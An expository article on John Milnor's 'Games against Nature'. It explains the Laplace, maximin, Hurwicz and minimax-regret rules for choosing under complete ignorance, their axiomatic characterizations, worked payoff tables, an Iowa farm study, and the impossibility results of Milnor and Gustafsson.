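# Milnor's "Games against Nature": why no rule for choosing without probabilities meets every axiom

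## Four rules for choosing without probabilities, and a table on which they disagree

In decision theory, a game against nature is a choice whose result depends on some fact about the world that the chooser neither controls nor knows. A farmer, for example, picks a crop variety before knowing the season's weather. If the chooser knows how probable each possible fact is, the standard advice is to weight each option's possible results by those probabilities and take the option with the best average. The American mathematician John Milnor took up the harder case, in which the chooser has no probabilities. In "Games against Nature", written in 1951 and published in 1954, he compared four rules that others had proposed for this case and proved that no rule can meet every requirement on a certain list, although each requirement looks reasonable by itself.

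### The payoff table and complete ignorance

The problem fits into a payoff table, with one row for each option and one column for each state, a state being one way the world might be. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, uses a traveller who wonders whether to pack an umbrella:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 15 | 15 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 18 |

The entries are utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is to the chooser. Staying dry with a light suitcase scores 18, staying dry with a heavy one 15, and getting soaked 0. The usual method for assigning such numbers, from the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses lotteries. A score of 15 here means that the traveller finds the heavy suitcase exactly as good as a lottery with five chances in six of the best outcome and one chance in six of the worst. Dice or cards supply the chances in that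 lottery, so the measurement requires no opinion about the weather. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius, but the ratios of differences are fixed. For example, the step from 0 to 15 is five times the step from 15 to 18 whatever zero point and unit are used. Numbers of this sort form an interval scale, which three of Milnor's four rules need because they average or subtract payoffs.

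Suppose first that the traveller knows the chance of rain. If the chance is one in ten, leaving the umbrella behind is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 on average, more than the 15 from taking it. If the chance is one in two, leaving the umbrella behind is worth only 9, so taking it is better. Decision theorists call this a choice under risk, and the traveller can make it by comparing averages. Hansson then changes the story so that the traveller has won a trip to a secret place where, for all the traveller knows, the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1. This is a choice under complete ignorance, in which the chooser knows which states are possible but has no information about their probabilities. Many textbooks say "uncertainty" instead, which Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, finds unfortunate because someone who knows the odds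 is still uncertain what will happen.

The word "game" can also mislead. In an ordinary game, a player doesn't know the other players' moves either, but Luce and Raiffa point out in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter of their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, that the theory reduces this uncertainty by assuming that each player knows what the others want and expects them to try to get it. In a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player therefore has reason to expect the opponent to choose the column that hurts that player most. Nature has no aims from which the chooser could predict its "move".

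An option can be ruled out without any special rule if another option does better in every state. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists on this. Choosing between the remaining options is harder because each does better in some states and worse in others.

### Four rules

Write u(i, j) for the payoff of option i in state j, and let there be n states.

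The oldest proposal treats all states as equally probable and takes the option with the highest average payoff, [u(i, 1) + … + u(i, n)] / n. This is the Laplace rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who put forward the equal-probability assumption in 1774. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, traces the idea further back, to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. The rule is attractive because someone with no reason to think one state likelier than another seems to have no reason to give either more weight.

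The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which he set out in full in his 1950 book, chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. It takes the smallest u(i, j) in each row and picks the row where that number is largest. This guarantees that the payoff will not fall below the chosen row's minimum in any state on the list. Von Neumann had already used the principle against intelligent opponents, and Wald applied it to nature. It is also the least demanding of the four rules, since it needs only a ranking of outcomes, not an interval scale.

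A guarantee can be expensive, though, and maximin disregards everything in a row except its lowest entry. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, suggested in 1951 that the best entry should count too. His rule takes the option with the highest value of

α × (best payoff in the row) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff in the row),

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that expresses the chooser's optimism. At α = 0 this is maximin again; at α = 1 only the best case matters. The appeal is that a chooser need not be wholly pessimistic or wholly optimistic. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post from 2020, locates the rule in a three-page discussion paper of February 1951 for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. Hansson notes that the British economist G. L. S. Shackle had brought up the same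 idea in 1949.

An analyst can find a chooser's α by asking which sure payoff the chooser considers exactly as good as an option that pays 0 in one state and 1 in the other. The Hurwicz score of that option is α, so the answer is α. Sources differ on which payoff α weights. Ellsberg restates Milnor's version, with α on the best payoff, in his 1962 Harvard thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*. Hansson puts α on the worst payoff, so a high value there means pessimism.

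The last rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 review of Wald's 1950 book. Sinn credits Jürg Niehans with the same principle in 1948. Savage proposed judging an option by how far it falls short of the best the chooser could have had in the same state. This shortfall, the regret r(i, j), equals the largest payoff in column j minus u(i, j), and the rule takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rationale is that a payoff of 0 should not count against an option if every option pays 0 in that state. According to Ellsberg, Savage disliked the word "regret" because it seemed to him too emotional and liable to suggest that the chooser must later find out what was missed, which the calculation does not require.

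Maximin and minimax regret both sound cautious, and people confuse them. Hansson distinguishes them with an invented choice between three ways of storing nuclear waste. Method 1 has payoffs of −1 if the rock stays stable, −100 in a geological catastrophe and −100 if people break into the store. Method 2 has payoffs of 0, −700 and −900, and method 3 has −20, −50 and −110. Neither rule selects method 2, which has by far the lowest worst payoff and the largest regret. Maximin selects method 1, because its worst payoff is −100 and method 3's is −110. But in a geological catastrophe method 1 does 50 worse than method 3, and this is its largest regret. Method 3's largest regret is only 20, so minimax regret selects method 3.

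### A table that separates all four

With four options and four states, one small table is enough to send each rule to a different row.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

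None of these rows is an obvious mistake: whichever two you compare, each pays more than the other somewhere. The Laplace rule selects row 1, whose payoffs add up to 5 where every other row adds up to 4. Maximin selects row 2, the only row that pays anything in state 3. The Hurwicz scores are 2α, 1, 4α and 3α from top to bottom, so row 3 comes first as soon as 4α exceeds 1, which means for any α above 1/4. (At exactly 1/4 it ties with row 2, and below that the Hurwicz rule agrees with maximin.)

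For the minimax-regret rule, take the largest payoff in each column, which gives 2, 4, 1 and 1, and subtract each entry from the largest in its column:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Row 4 wins because its payoff in every state is within 1 of the best available, while every other row falls short by at least 2 in some state.

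The four rules disagree about more than which row is best. Row 2, the best option by maximin, is the worst by minimax regret, because its constant payoff of 1 is 3 units below the best payoff in state 2. Hurwicz's rule also ranks it last when α is above 1/2. So the rules are not approximations to one underlying answer, and someone who hoped to play safe by choosing what most of them recommend would find no majority here.

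### Seventeen farm decisions

A table built to make the rules disagree can't show how often they disagree in practice. In *Application of Game Theory Models To Decisions on Farm Practices* (1960), Walker, Heady and colleagues applied the rules to agricultural records at Iowa State University. They took 17 decisions of the kind farmers face, including which variety to sow, how much fertilizer to apply, and how many animals to put on a pasture. Each option was a row, and each past year of results from Iowa's experimental farms, with its own weather, insects and disease, was a state of nature. In the variety problems, the payoffs were bushels per acre.

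For oats in northeast Iowa, the Laplace rule selected a single variety, Clarion. Maximin gave a mix of 56 percent of the land in Clintland and 44 percent in Sauk, which raised the guaranteed yield 5 bushels above that of any other plan. Minimax regret gave 66 percent Clarion, 25 percent Clintland and 9 percent Sauk.

As those percentages show, the study allowed mixed plans. Suppose two options pay (2, 3) and (4, 1) in two states. Choosing one outright guarantees at most 2, but putting three quarters of the land under the first and one quarter under the second pays 2.5 in both states. A farmer can do this in a single season by dividing a field, whereas someone choosing between indivisible options could only mix by drawing lots. The Laplace rule never gains from mixing, since the average of a mixture can't exceed the average of the best option in it. Mixing also somewhat weakens the case for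 row 4 in the table above. Equal parts of rows 1 and 3 pay (1, 3, 0, ½), which is as much as row 4 in the first three states and more in the fourth, with the same largest regret of 1.

Maximin and the Laplace rule gave the same plan in 8 of the 17 problems. Walker and colleagues also found that no other rule's plan ever kept regret as low as the minimax-regret plan did, so the minimax-regret plan differed from the others in all 17. It usually fell between the other two, with the second-highest guaranteed minimum in 14 problems. The maximin plan was the safest, but in 10 problems it also had the lowest possible maximum.

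The counts are only rough evidence of how often the rules diverge. The runs of years were short because the newer varieties had been in trials for only a few seasons, and some of the differences in yield may have been due to chance. The yields are also measured in bushels, not utilities, and a few extra bushels may be worth far more to a family in a disastrous year than in a good one. Finally, a farmer with several years of records is not completely ignorant. According to the study, a confident farmer might attach probabilities to the years and treat the problem as one of risk.

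Walker and colleagues proposed matching the rule to the farmer instead of looking for one best rule. They suggested maximin for a farmer whom one bad harvest could put out of business, and the Laplace rule for one who can stay in farming long enough to earn the average payoff.

### Milnor's paper

That is sensible advice to an extension office, but it leaves open whether any of the rules is a reasonable way to choose. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of later work, calls it "disturbing" that the rules can give different and even opposite results, and concludes that choosing between them requires arguments from axioms, which are general requirements that a good rule should meet. Milnor had already taken this approach in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a research memorandum (RM-679) for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. Its abstract describes an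 axiomatic study of such rules and a discussion of equilibrium in games that several people play against nature at once.

The version that most people cite is an eleven-page chapter in *Decision Processes* (1954), a volume that Robert Thrall, Clyde Coombs and Robert Davis edited after a University of Michigan seminar in Santa Monica in the summer of 1952. In a review of the book, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1955) judged its nineteen articles uneven, but he counted Milnor's among those with "definitive results" and called it the most substantial contribution to the part on individual and social choice. As Suppes accurately summarized the argument, Milnor lists properties that one would want a rule to have, shows that each of the four rules lacks at least one of them, and then finds for each rule a selection from the list that only that rule satisfies. Luce and Raiffa discussed the same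 four rules with a longer list of axioms in 1957, and their textbook brought the problem to many more readers than a RAND memorandum could reach.

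## The case for each rule, stated in axioms

Milnor's axioms apply to a rule's whole ranking of the options, not only to its top choice, and a rule meets an axiom only if it does so on every payoff table. Ordering, strong domination and convexity restrict the ranking within a single table. The other axioms restrict how the ranking may change when the table changes.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
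| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. |
| Symmetry | The labels and the order of the options and states make no difference. |
| Strong domination | An option that pays strictly more than another in every state ranks above it. |
| Continuity | If a series of tables approaches a limit, and A ranks at least as high as B in every table of the series, then A ranks at least as high as B in the limit. |
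| Linearity | Multiplying every payoff in the table by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every payoff, leaves the ranking unchanged. |
| Row adjunction | Adding a new option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged. |
| Special row adjunction | Adding a new option leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged if in every state some old option pays at least as much as the new one. |
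| Column linearity | Adding the same number to every payoff in one column leaves the ranking unchanged. |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of an existing column leaves the ranking unchanged. |
| Convexity | If two options tie, an even mixture of them, which pays the average of their two payoffs in each state, ranks at least as high as either. |

Linearity requires that changing the utilities' zero point or unit not change anyone's choice, since both are arbitrary. Row adjunction is better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls column linearity "bonus invariance". The idea is that a bonus or penalty added to every option in a given state is no reason to choose differently.

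Column duplication requires that the choice not depend on how finely the chooser divides the world into states. Cordone (2024), in *Decision Methods and Models*, gives the example of replacing the state "weekday" with five states, Monday to Friday, when each option pays the same on all five. According to Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any other, because a chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities should not care how many parts a state is divided into. Symmetry is the only other axiom on the list that concerns ignorance. Someone with definite, unequal probabilities for the states could accept the remaining eight.

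The four selections of axioms that single out the four rules all include ordering, symmetry and strong domination.

### The Laplace rule

Only the Laplace rule satisfies those three axioms together with row adjunction and column linearity. None of the five mentions probability, so the proof derives the rule's equal weights without assuming them.

The proof first shows that rearranging a row's payoffs among the states does not change its rank, which the other theorems also need. Consider a table with two options, A = (5, 1, 0) and B = (1, 5, 0). Exchanging the labels of the two options produces the same new table as exchanging the labels of the first two states. Suppose the rule ranked A above B. Then symmetry between states would require A to rank above B in the new table, while symmetry between options would require B to rank above A. So A and B must tie. *Characterizing cautious choice*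 (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives a version of this argument for any two rows that differ by one exchange. By row adjunction, the tie also holds in any larger table, and a series of exchanges can produce any order of the payoffs.

Now compare (5, 1, 0) with (2, 2, 2), which have the same average. Sort both rows from smallest to largest, subtract the smaller entry in each column from both entries, and repeat:

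| Step | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Sort | (0, 1, 5) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Subtract 0, 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Sorting preserves the ranking because rearranging a row's entries does not change its rank, and subtracting preserves it by column linearity. The rows end up identical, so they tie, and the original rows must tie too.

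This works for any two rows with equal averages. Each subtraction takes the same total from both rows, so their averages stay equal. After the first subtraction no entry is negative, and as long as any positive entry remains, sorting puts a positive number at the end of both rows. The next subtraction turns at least one of these into zero. Existing zeros stay zero, so the process must end, and it can end only with the rows equal.

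If the averages differ, strong domination ranks the option with the higher average first. For example, (5, 4, 0) has an average of 3. Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives (4, 3, −1), which has an average of 2 and therefore ties with (2, 2, 2). Since (5, 4, 0) has a higher payoff than (4, 3, −1) in every state, it ranks above both.

Someone who doubts column linearity can reach the same rule by replacing it with Maskin's requirement that adding a state in which all options pay the same should not change their ranking. Together with ordering, symmetry, row adjunction, continuity, linearity and admissibility (an option that pays at least as much everywhere and more somewhere ranks higher), this requirement again leaves only the Laplace rule. Maximin violates it. If one option pays 1 in every state and another pays 2, maximin prefers the second, but it ranks them equally once a state is added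 in which both pay 0.

### The Hurwicz rule

Replacing column linearity with column duplication, continuity and linearity singles out the Hurwicz family of rules, one for each α from 0 to 1. The proof first shows that only an option's best and worst payoffs can matter, and then how they must combine.

If A pays at least as much as B in every state, then adding any small amount to each of A's payoffs makes it rank above B, by strong domination. As that amount shrinks to zero, continuity implies that A itself ranks at least as high as B.

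When (0, 0, 10) is compared with (10, 10, 0), the first two columns are identical, so column duplication lets us delete one. That leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0), which tie because they contain the same payoffs. Since (10, 10, 0) also ties with its rearrangement (0, 10, 10), (0, 0, 10) ties with (0, 10, 10). A row such as (0, 5, 10) ranks at least as high as (0, 0, 10) and no higher than (0, 10, 10), so it ties with both. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives this argument for three states, and it works for any number. With ten states, an option that pays 10 in nine of them and 0 in the other is no better than one that pays 10 in a single state and 0 in the rest.

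The argument gets this strong result from mild-looking axioms by linking one tie to the next, which only works if ties are transitive. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, also started from the requirement that certain changes to the states shouldn't affect the choice, but ties are necessarily intransitive in the rules they arrived at.

The second half starts with an option that pays 0 at worst and 1 at best. Strong domination ranks it above any negative sure payoff and below any sure payoff greater than 1. Continuity makes it tie with some sure payoff from 0 to 1, and that payoff is α. Linearity extends this result to options with other payoffs. If α is 0.3, for example, multiplying all payoffs by 20 and adding 10 turns the option into one that pays between 10 and 30, and turns the sure 0.3 into a sure 16. The two still tie, and 16 is the option's Hurwicz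 score, 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10. In general, an option with worst payoff m and best payoff M ties with a sure payoff of m + α(M − m), or αM + (1 − α)m. Strong domination ranks sure payoffs by size, so it ranks the options by their Hurwicz scores.

Continuity matters less here than it seems to. Maskin shows that if one drops it and assumes the extended form of domination directly, the rule must still choose from the options with the highest Hurwicz score, though it may break ties between them in some further way.

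The first half of the proof is an important theorem in its own right. Hurwicz published a version in a discussion paper at the end of 1951, and Kenneth Arrow, another economist, later helped him simplify it. In its final form, in Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, it concerns the set of options that a chooser selects from a table, and it has four conditions:

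- If some of the options selected from a larger table are still available in a smaller one, the chooser selects exactly those from the smaller one.
- Relabelling options or states makes no difference.
- Deleting a duplicate column makes no difference.
- If one option pays at least as much as another in every state, the chooser never selects the second and rejects the first.

Under these conditions the selection depends only on each option's best and worst payoffs, and raising either never counts against an option. The theorem requires neither continuity nor linearity, and Maskin points out that it holds even if the payoffs only rank the outcomes.

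The result supports a larger family of rules that includes the Hurwicz rule, although *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* calls it a strong argument for the Hurwicz rule. A chooser could give the best payoff less weight when the gap between best and worst is wide, and still meet all four conditions. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) recommends another member of the family, which ranks options by their worst payoffs and uses the best payoffs only to break ties. Milnor's theorem excludes this rule because it violates continuity. The rule ranks a sure payoff of 1/k above the row (0, 5) however large k is, but ranks the limit, a sure payoff of 0, below (0, 5).

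The theorem holds even without states. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) considers a chooser who knows only which outcomes each option might have. It keeps the first of the four conditions and replaces the rest with one new condition: if every outcome of one option is at least as good as every outcome of another, then adding the same outcome to both leaves the first at least as good as the second. Suppose the outcomes are m, x and M, from worst to best. M is at least as good as anything in {x, M}, so adding m to both makes {m, M} at least as good as {m, x, M}. Everything in {m, x} is at least as good as m, so adding M to both makes {m, x, M} at least as good as {m, M}. The two options therefore tie, so the middle outcome again makes no difference.

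### The maximin rule

Maximin has the same axioms as the Hurwicz rule, with convexity in place of linearity. As before, only the best and worst payoffs can matter. To show that the best payoff doesn't matter either, Milnor used three rows, which Maskin reproduces:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | m | M |
| B | m | M | m |
| Even mixture of A and B | m | (m + M)/2 | (m + M)/2 |

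A and B contain the same payoffs and tie, so by convexity the mixture ranks at least as high as A. But the mixture's worst payoff is the same as A's and its best payoff is lower, so it can't rank above A. So the two tie, and lowering an option's best payoff halfway to its worst doesn't change its rank. If m is 0 and M is 8, the best payoff can fall to 4, then to 2, then to 1, and by continuity all the way to 0. Every option therefore ties with a sure payoff equal to its worst payoff.

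The case for maximin thus depends heavily on convexity. As Mosquera and colleagues interpret this axiom, someone who finds two options equally good doesn't mind tossing a coin to decide between them. Here they may even prefer the coin, because it gives an even chance of M in two states, whereas option A pays M only in state 3. Some economists call such a preference ambiguity aversion, but Puppe and Schlag (2006) avoid the term in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* because it lacks a formal definition.

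This defence of maximin relies on convexity, which averages utilities that usually come from lotteries with known chances, although the rule needs only a ranking of outcomes. Maskin found it strange to base a theory that rejects probabilities on probabilistic axioms, and he gave a second characterization without them. He dropped convexity and required that the ranking of options stay the same under any change to the payoffs that preserves their order. He also required "weak pessimism", meaning that the chooser at least once selects an option over another with a higher best payoff. Suppose the chooser prefers an option that pays between 3 and 5 to one that pays between 1 and 9. Order-preserving changes can turn 1, 3, 5 and 9 into any other four numbers in the same order. This one preference therefore commits the chooser to preferring the higher worst payoff whenever one option's payoffs lie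 strictly between the other's worst and best, and the other axioms extend this to the remaining cases.

Milnor's proof also exchanges payoffs between states, so it assumes that a payoff that can occur in one state can occur in the others. Puppe and Schlag show that without this assumption, maximin is not the only rule that meets Milnor's axioms for it. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Plan A pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and plan B pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects B. A rule that ranks plans only by their worst payoff among booms, whenever a boom is possible, selects A. This second rule also meets all of Milnor's axioms for maximin, because recessions and booms share no payoffs that could be exchanged under the symmetry axiom. Puppe and Schlag prove that maximin is again the only rule if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap and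 one more axiom is added, which requires that the ranking not change when every option is mixed in the same proportion with the same sure payoff.

With infinitely many states, maximin can violate strong domination. If one option yields 1/k in state k and another yields 2/k, maximin ranks them equally because both have payoffs arbitrarily close to 0, although the second yields more in every state. Mosquera and colleagues therefore had to replace strong domination when they extended the characterization to infinite tables. Their condition requires a chooser who selects an option to also select any option that yields at least as much in every state and more in some.

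### The minimax-regret rule

Minimax regret is the only one of the four rules that satisfies both column linearity and column duplication. Its full set of axioms is those two, the three common axioms, continuity, convexity and special row adjunction.

By column linearity, subtracting the largest payoff in each column from every entry in that column does not change the ranking. Hansson's traveller has payoffs of (15, 15) with an umbrella and (0, 18) without one, so the largest payoffs are 15 in rain and 18 otherwise. Subtracting them gives (0, −3) and (−15, 0). The best entry in each column is now 0, and every other entry is a regret with a minus sign.

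The rest of the proof follows the one for maximin, which adds rows such as rearrangements and mixtures. Ordinary row adjunction is not available, but the special version is enough because no added row has an entry above 0, and in every state some old option already reaches 0. A row of zeros, added at the start, keeps the column maxima at 0 while the proof sets other rows aside. The options are therefore ranked by their worst entry. In the umbrella table −3 is higher than −15, so the traveller packs the umbrella.

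Puppe and Schlag think column linearity has little intuitive appeal. They follow the statistician Herman Chernoff in using a different condition, which leads to the same rule. The condition is that the ranking of the options should not change when a coin toss decides whether the chooser gets to choose at all. If the chooser does not get to choose, the payoff depends only on the state.

Puppe and Schlag also reverse special row adjunction, so that a new option leaves the old ranking unchanged if, in every state, it pays at least as much as some old option. The only rule that meets this axiom and their others is "maximin joy", which measures each payoff from the worst payoff in the same state and picks the option whose smallest gain is largest. So special row adjunction makes the best available payoff, rather than the worst, the standard of comparison. This is a weak point in the case for minimax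 regret, because it isn't obvious why a new option that is best in some state should be allowed to change the ranking when one that is worst in some state is not.

### Rules against axioms

An investment example from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* can show where each rule fails. The states are three economic scenarios.

| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 |
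| Stock 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| Stock 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| Stock 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 |

The Laplace rule selects stock 4, which averages 41 against 40.3 for stock 2. Splitting scenario 1 in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, makes the first column appear twice. Stock 4 then averages 36.25 and stock 2 averages 42.5, so the rule switches to stock 2, which violates column duplication.

Maximin selects stock 1, whose worst payoff is 23. If every stock pays 3 more in scenario 1, the worst payoff of stock 4 rises from 22 to 25 and maximin selects stock 4 instead, which violates column linearity. The Hurwicz rule with α at one half selects stock 4 in the original table, with a score of 49 against 48.5 for stock 3. If every stock pays 5 less in scenario 1, stock 4 scores 46.5 and stock 3 scores 47.5, so the rule selects stock 3. The Hurwicz rule also violates convexity for every α above 0. The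 rows (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) both score 8α, but their even mixture, (0, 4, 4), scores only 4α.

Minimax regret selects stock 2, whose largest regret is 26, over stock 4, whose largest regret is 27. Suppose we add a new stock that pays 100 in scenario 2 and nothing otherwise. The largest regret of stock 2 rises to 30 while that of stock 4 stays at 27, so the rule switches to stock 4 even though it rejects the new stock. This breaks row adjunction but not the special version, because the new stock pays more than every old one in scenario 2. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, used this sensitivity by treating failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the behaviour that lets an observer recognise that a chooser perceives ambiguity.

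In the table below, "key" marks the axioms that together single out a rule, "yes" marks other axioms it satisfies, and "no" marks those it violates.

| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz (α above 0) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | key | key | key | key |
| Symmetry | key | key | key | key |
| Strong domination | key | key | key | key |
| Continuity | yes | key | key | key |
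| Linearity | yes | yes | key | yes |
| Row adjunction | key | key | key | no |
| Special row adjunction | yes | yes | yes | key |
| Column linearity | key | no | no | key |
| Column duplication | no | key | key | key |
| Convexity | yes | key | no | key |

Cordone draws up a similar table without convexity, and there maximin and the Hurwicz rule have identical entries.

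## Why the axioms conflict, and which one to give up

No rule can meet all ten axioms, because six of them cannot all hold together: ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication. By the theorem about the Laplace rule, any rule that meets the first five is the Laplace rule, which violates column duplication. A direct proof takes a few more lines and shows where it uses each axiom.

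### The contradiction

| Step | Options that tie | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Symmetry: exchanging the states turns each option into the other |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Column duplication, applied to state 2 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | Symmetry |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Row adjunction lets all three options share a table, and by ordering two options that tie with (1, 0, 0) tie with each other |
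| 5 | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Column linearity: subtract 1 from both payoffs in state 2 |

By symmetry, the single 1 in step 5 could stand in any column, so (0, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 1, 0) and with (1, 0, 0). Adding 1 to column 3 turns the tie with (0, 1, 0) into a tie between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding 1 to columns 2 and 3 turns the tie with (1, 0, 0) into a tie between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The ties form a chain from (0, 0, 0) through (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1), so a sure 0 ties with a sure 1, which contradicts strong domination because that axiom ranks the sure 1 higher.

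Giving up any one of the six axioms removes the contradiction, since for each of them some rule meets the other five:

| Axiom given up | A rule that meets the other five |
|---|---|
| Ordering | Rank one option above another if it pays more in every state, and otherwise leave the two unranked |
| Symmetry | Rank options by their payoffs in state 1 alone |
| Strong domination | Rank all options equally |
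| Row adjunction | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Maximin or the Hurwicz rule |
| Column duplication | The Laplace rule |

A rule that ranks every option equally is useless as advice, and someone who knows nothing about the states has no reason to look only at state 1. Most of the dispute has therefore been about the other four axioms.

### Column duplication

As the stock example showed, splitting a state in two can change the Laplace rule's choice. Gustafsson gives a smaller example with two options that pay (8, 2) and (1, 7). The rule selects the first, which averages 5 against the second's 4. Splitting state 2 changes the payoffs to (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7), and the rule then selects the second, which now averages 5 against the first's 4. The British economist Ken Binmore considered this fatal in his 2009 book *Rational Decisions*. He asked why, if we are completely ignorant, we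 should accept a principle that treats two copies of one state as different states with equal probabilities.

A chooser who has probabilities doesn't have this problem. If state 2 has a probability of 1/2, its two parts share that 1/2 and state 1 keeps the rest. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, makes such sharing an axiom for games between several players. When a player's action gets an identical copy, the two may divide the original's probability, and all other probabilities stay the same. Under the Laplace rule, each part of state 2 gets a full share, so the weight of state 1 drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

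Column duplication has a drawback too, because it makes the number of good states irrelevant. Suppose someone draws one of a hundred numbered balls by a method you know nothing about. One bet pays 1 if the ball is number 1, and another pays 1 if it is any other number. The columns for balls 2 to 100 are identical, and deleting 98 of them leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie. A defender of the axiom can reply that the draw may be rigged, and that only someone who treats the balls as equally likely has a reason to prefer the second bet. This reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must be indifferent between the two bets however many balls there are.

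### Gustafsson's theorem

Binmore's objection counts against the Laplace rule only if some acceptable rule avoids it. Gustafsson proved that no rule can meet column duplication together with admissibility, symmetry, row adjunction and transitivity. His proof needs three options, in a table where state 2 has been split into 2a and 2b:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
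| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the split, A is (2, 1) and B is (1, 2), so they tie by symmetry. They still tie after the split by column duplication, and adding C doesn't break the tie, by row adjunction. B and C also tie, because exchanging states 1 and 2b turns one into the other. So A ties with C by transitivity. But C has a higher payoff than A in state 2a and the same payoff elsewhere, so it should rank higher by admissibility.

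The argument resembles the first four steps of the earlier proof. It doesn't need column linearity, but it replaces strong domination with admissibility, a stricter condition. Gustafsson defends admissibility on the grounds that C has an advantage over A and no disadvantage. He concludes that the usual objection to the Laplace rule "proves too much", because it would also exclude every plausible rival.

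Maximin and the Hurwicz rule meet column duplication only because they violate admissibility. A pricing example from Puppe and Schlag shows how serious that violation can be. A firm with a unit cost of 1 must set a whole-number price without knowing its rival's price, which may be anything from 0 to 4. The only customer buys from the cheaper seller and will pay at most 4. At a price of 1, the firm earns nothing whatever the rival does. At a price of 3, it earns 2 if the rival charges 4, an average of 1 if the rival also charges 3, and nothing otherwise. The higher price never earns less and sometimes earns more, yet maximin ranks the two equally because each earns 0 in its worst case.

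Using admissibility to break maximin's ties can make the ranking intransitive. In the table above, all three options have a worst payoff of 1, so C would rank above A while B tied with both. Lexicographic maximin, or leximin, instead breaks ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. Its ranking is transitive and meets admissibility. But it ranks A and B equally before the split and B above A afterwards, so it also depends on how the chooser divides the states.

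Leximin is still a serious rival to the Laplace rule. Maskin considers a set of axioms that uses only the order of the payoffs and includes symmetry, row adjunction and admissibility. He shows that only leximin and its optimistic mirror image, which compares the best payoffs first, satisfy them all. He also formulated a weaker column duplication, which applies only when no two options share a payoff. Leximin meets this version because the options' worst payoffs then always differ and settle the ranking. Gustafsson's theorem therefore removes the main objection to the Laplace rule but doesn't establish the rule.

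The theorem also leaves the division into states as arbitrary as before. Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but almost any split would pass this test, because someone could offer a bet on almost anything, including life on Mars. If the test covered only the available options, adding an option could change the list of states and with it the ranking of the old options, which would violate row adjunction.

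Assigning equal probabilities to an option's possible outcomes instead of to states doesn't help, because options A and C can each bring 1 or 2 and would tie again. Ben Larbi and colleagues do without states altogether, but then even strong domination loses its justification. Suppose one option may bring 4 or 2 and another 3 or 1. If the first brings 4 where the second brings 3, and 2 where the second brings 1, it is better in every state. Without states, we can't rule out that the first brings 2 just when the second would have brought 3.

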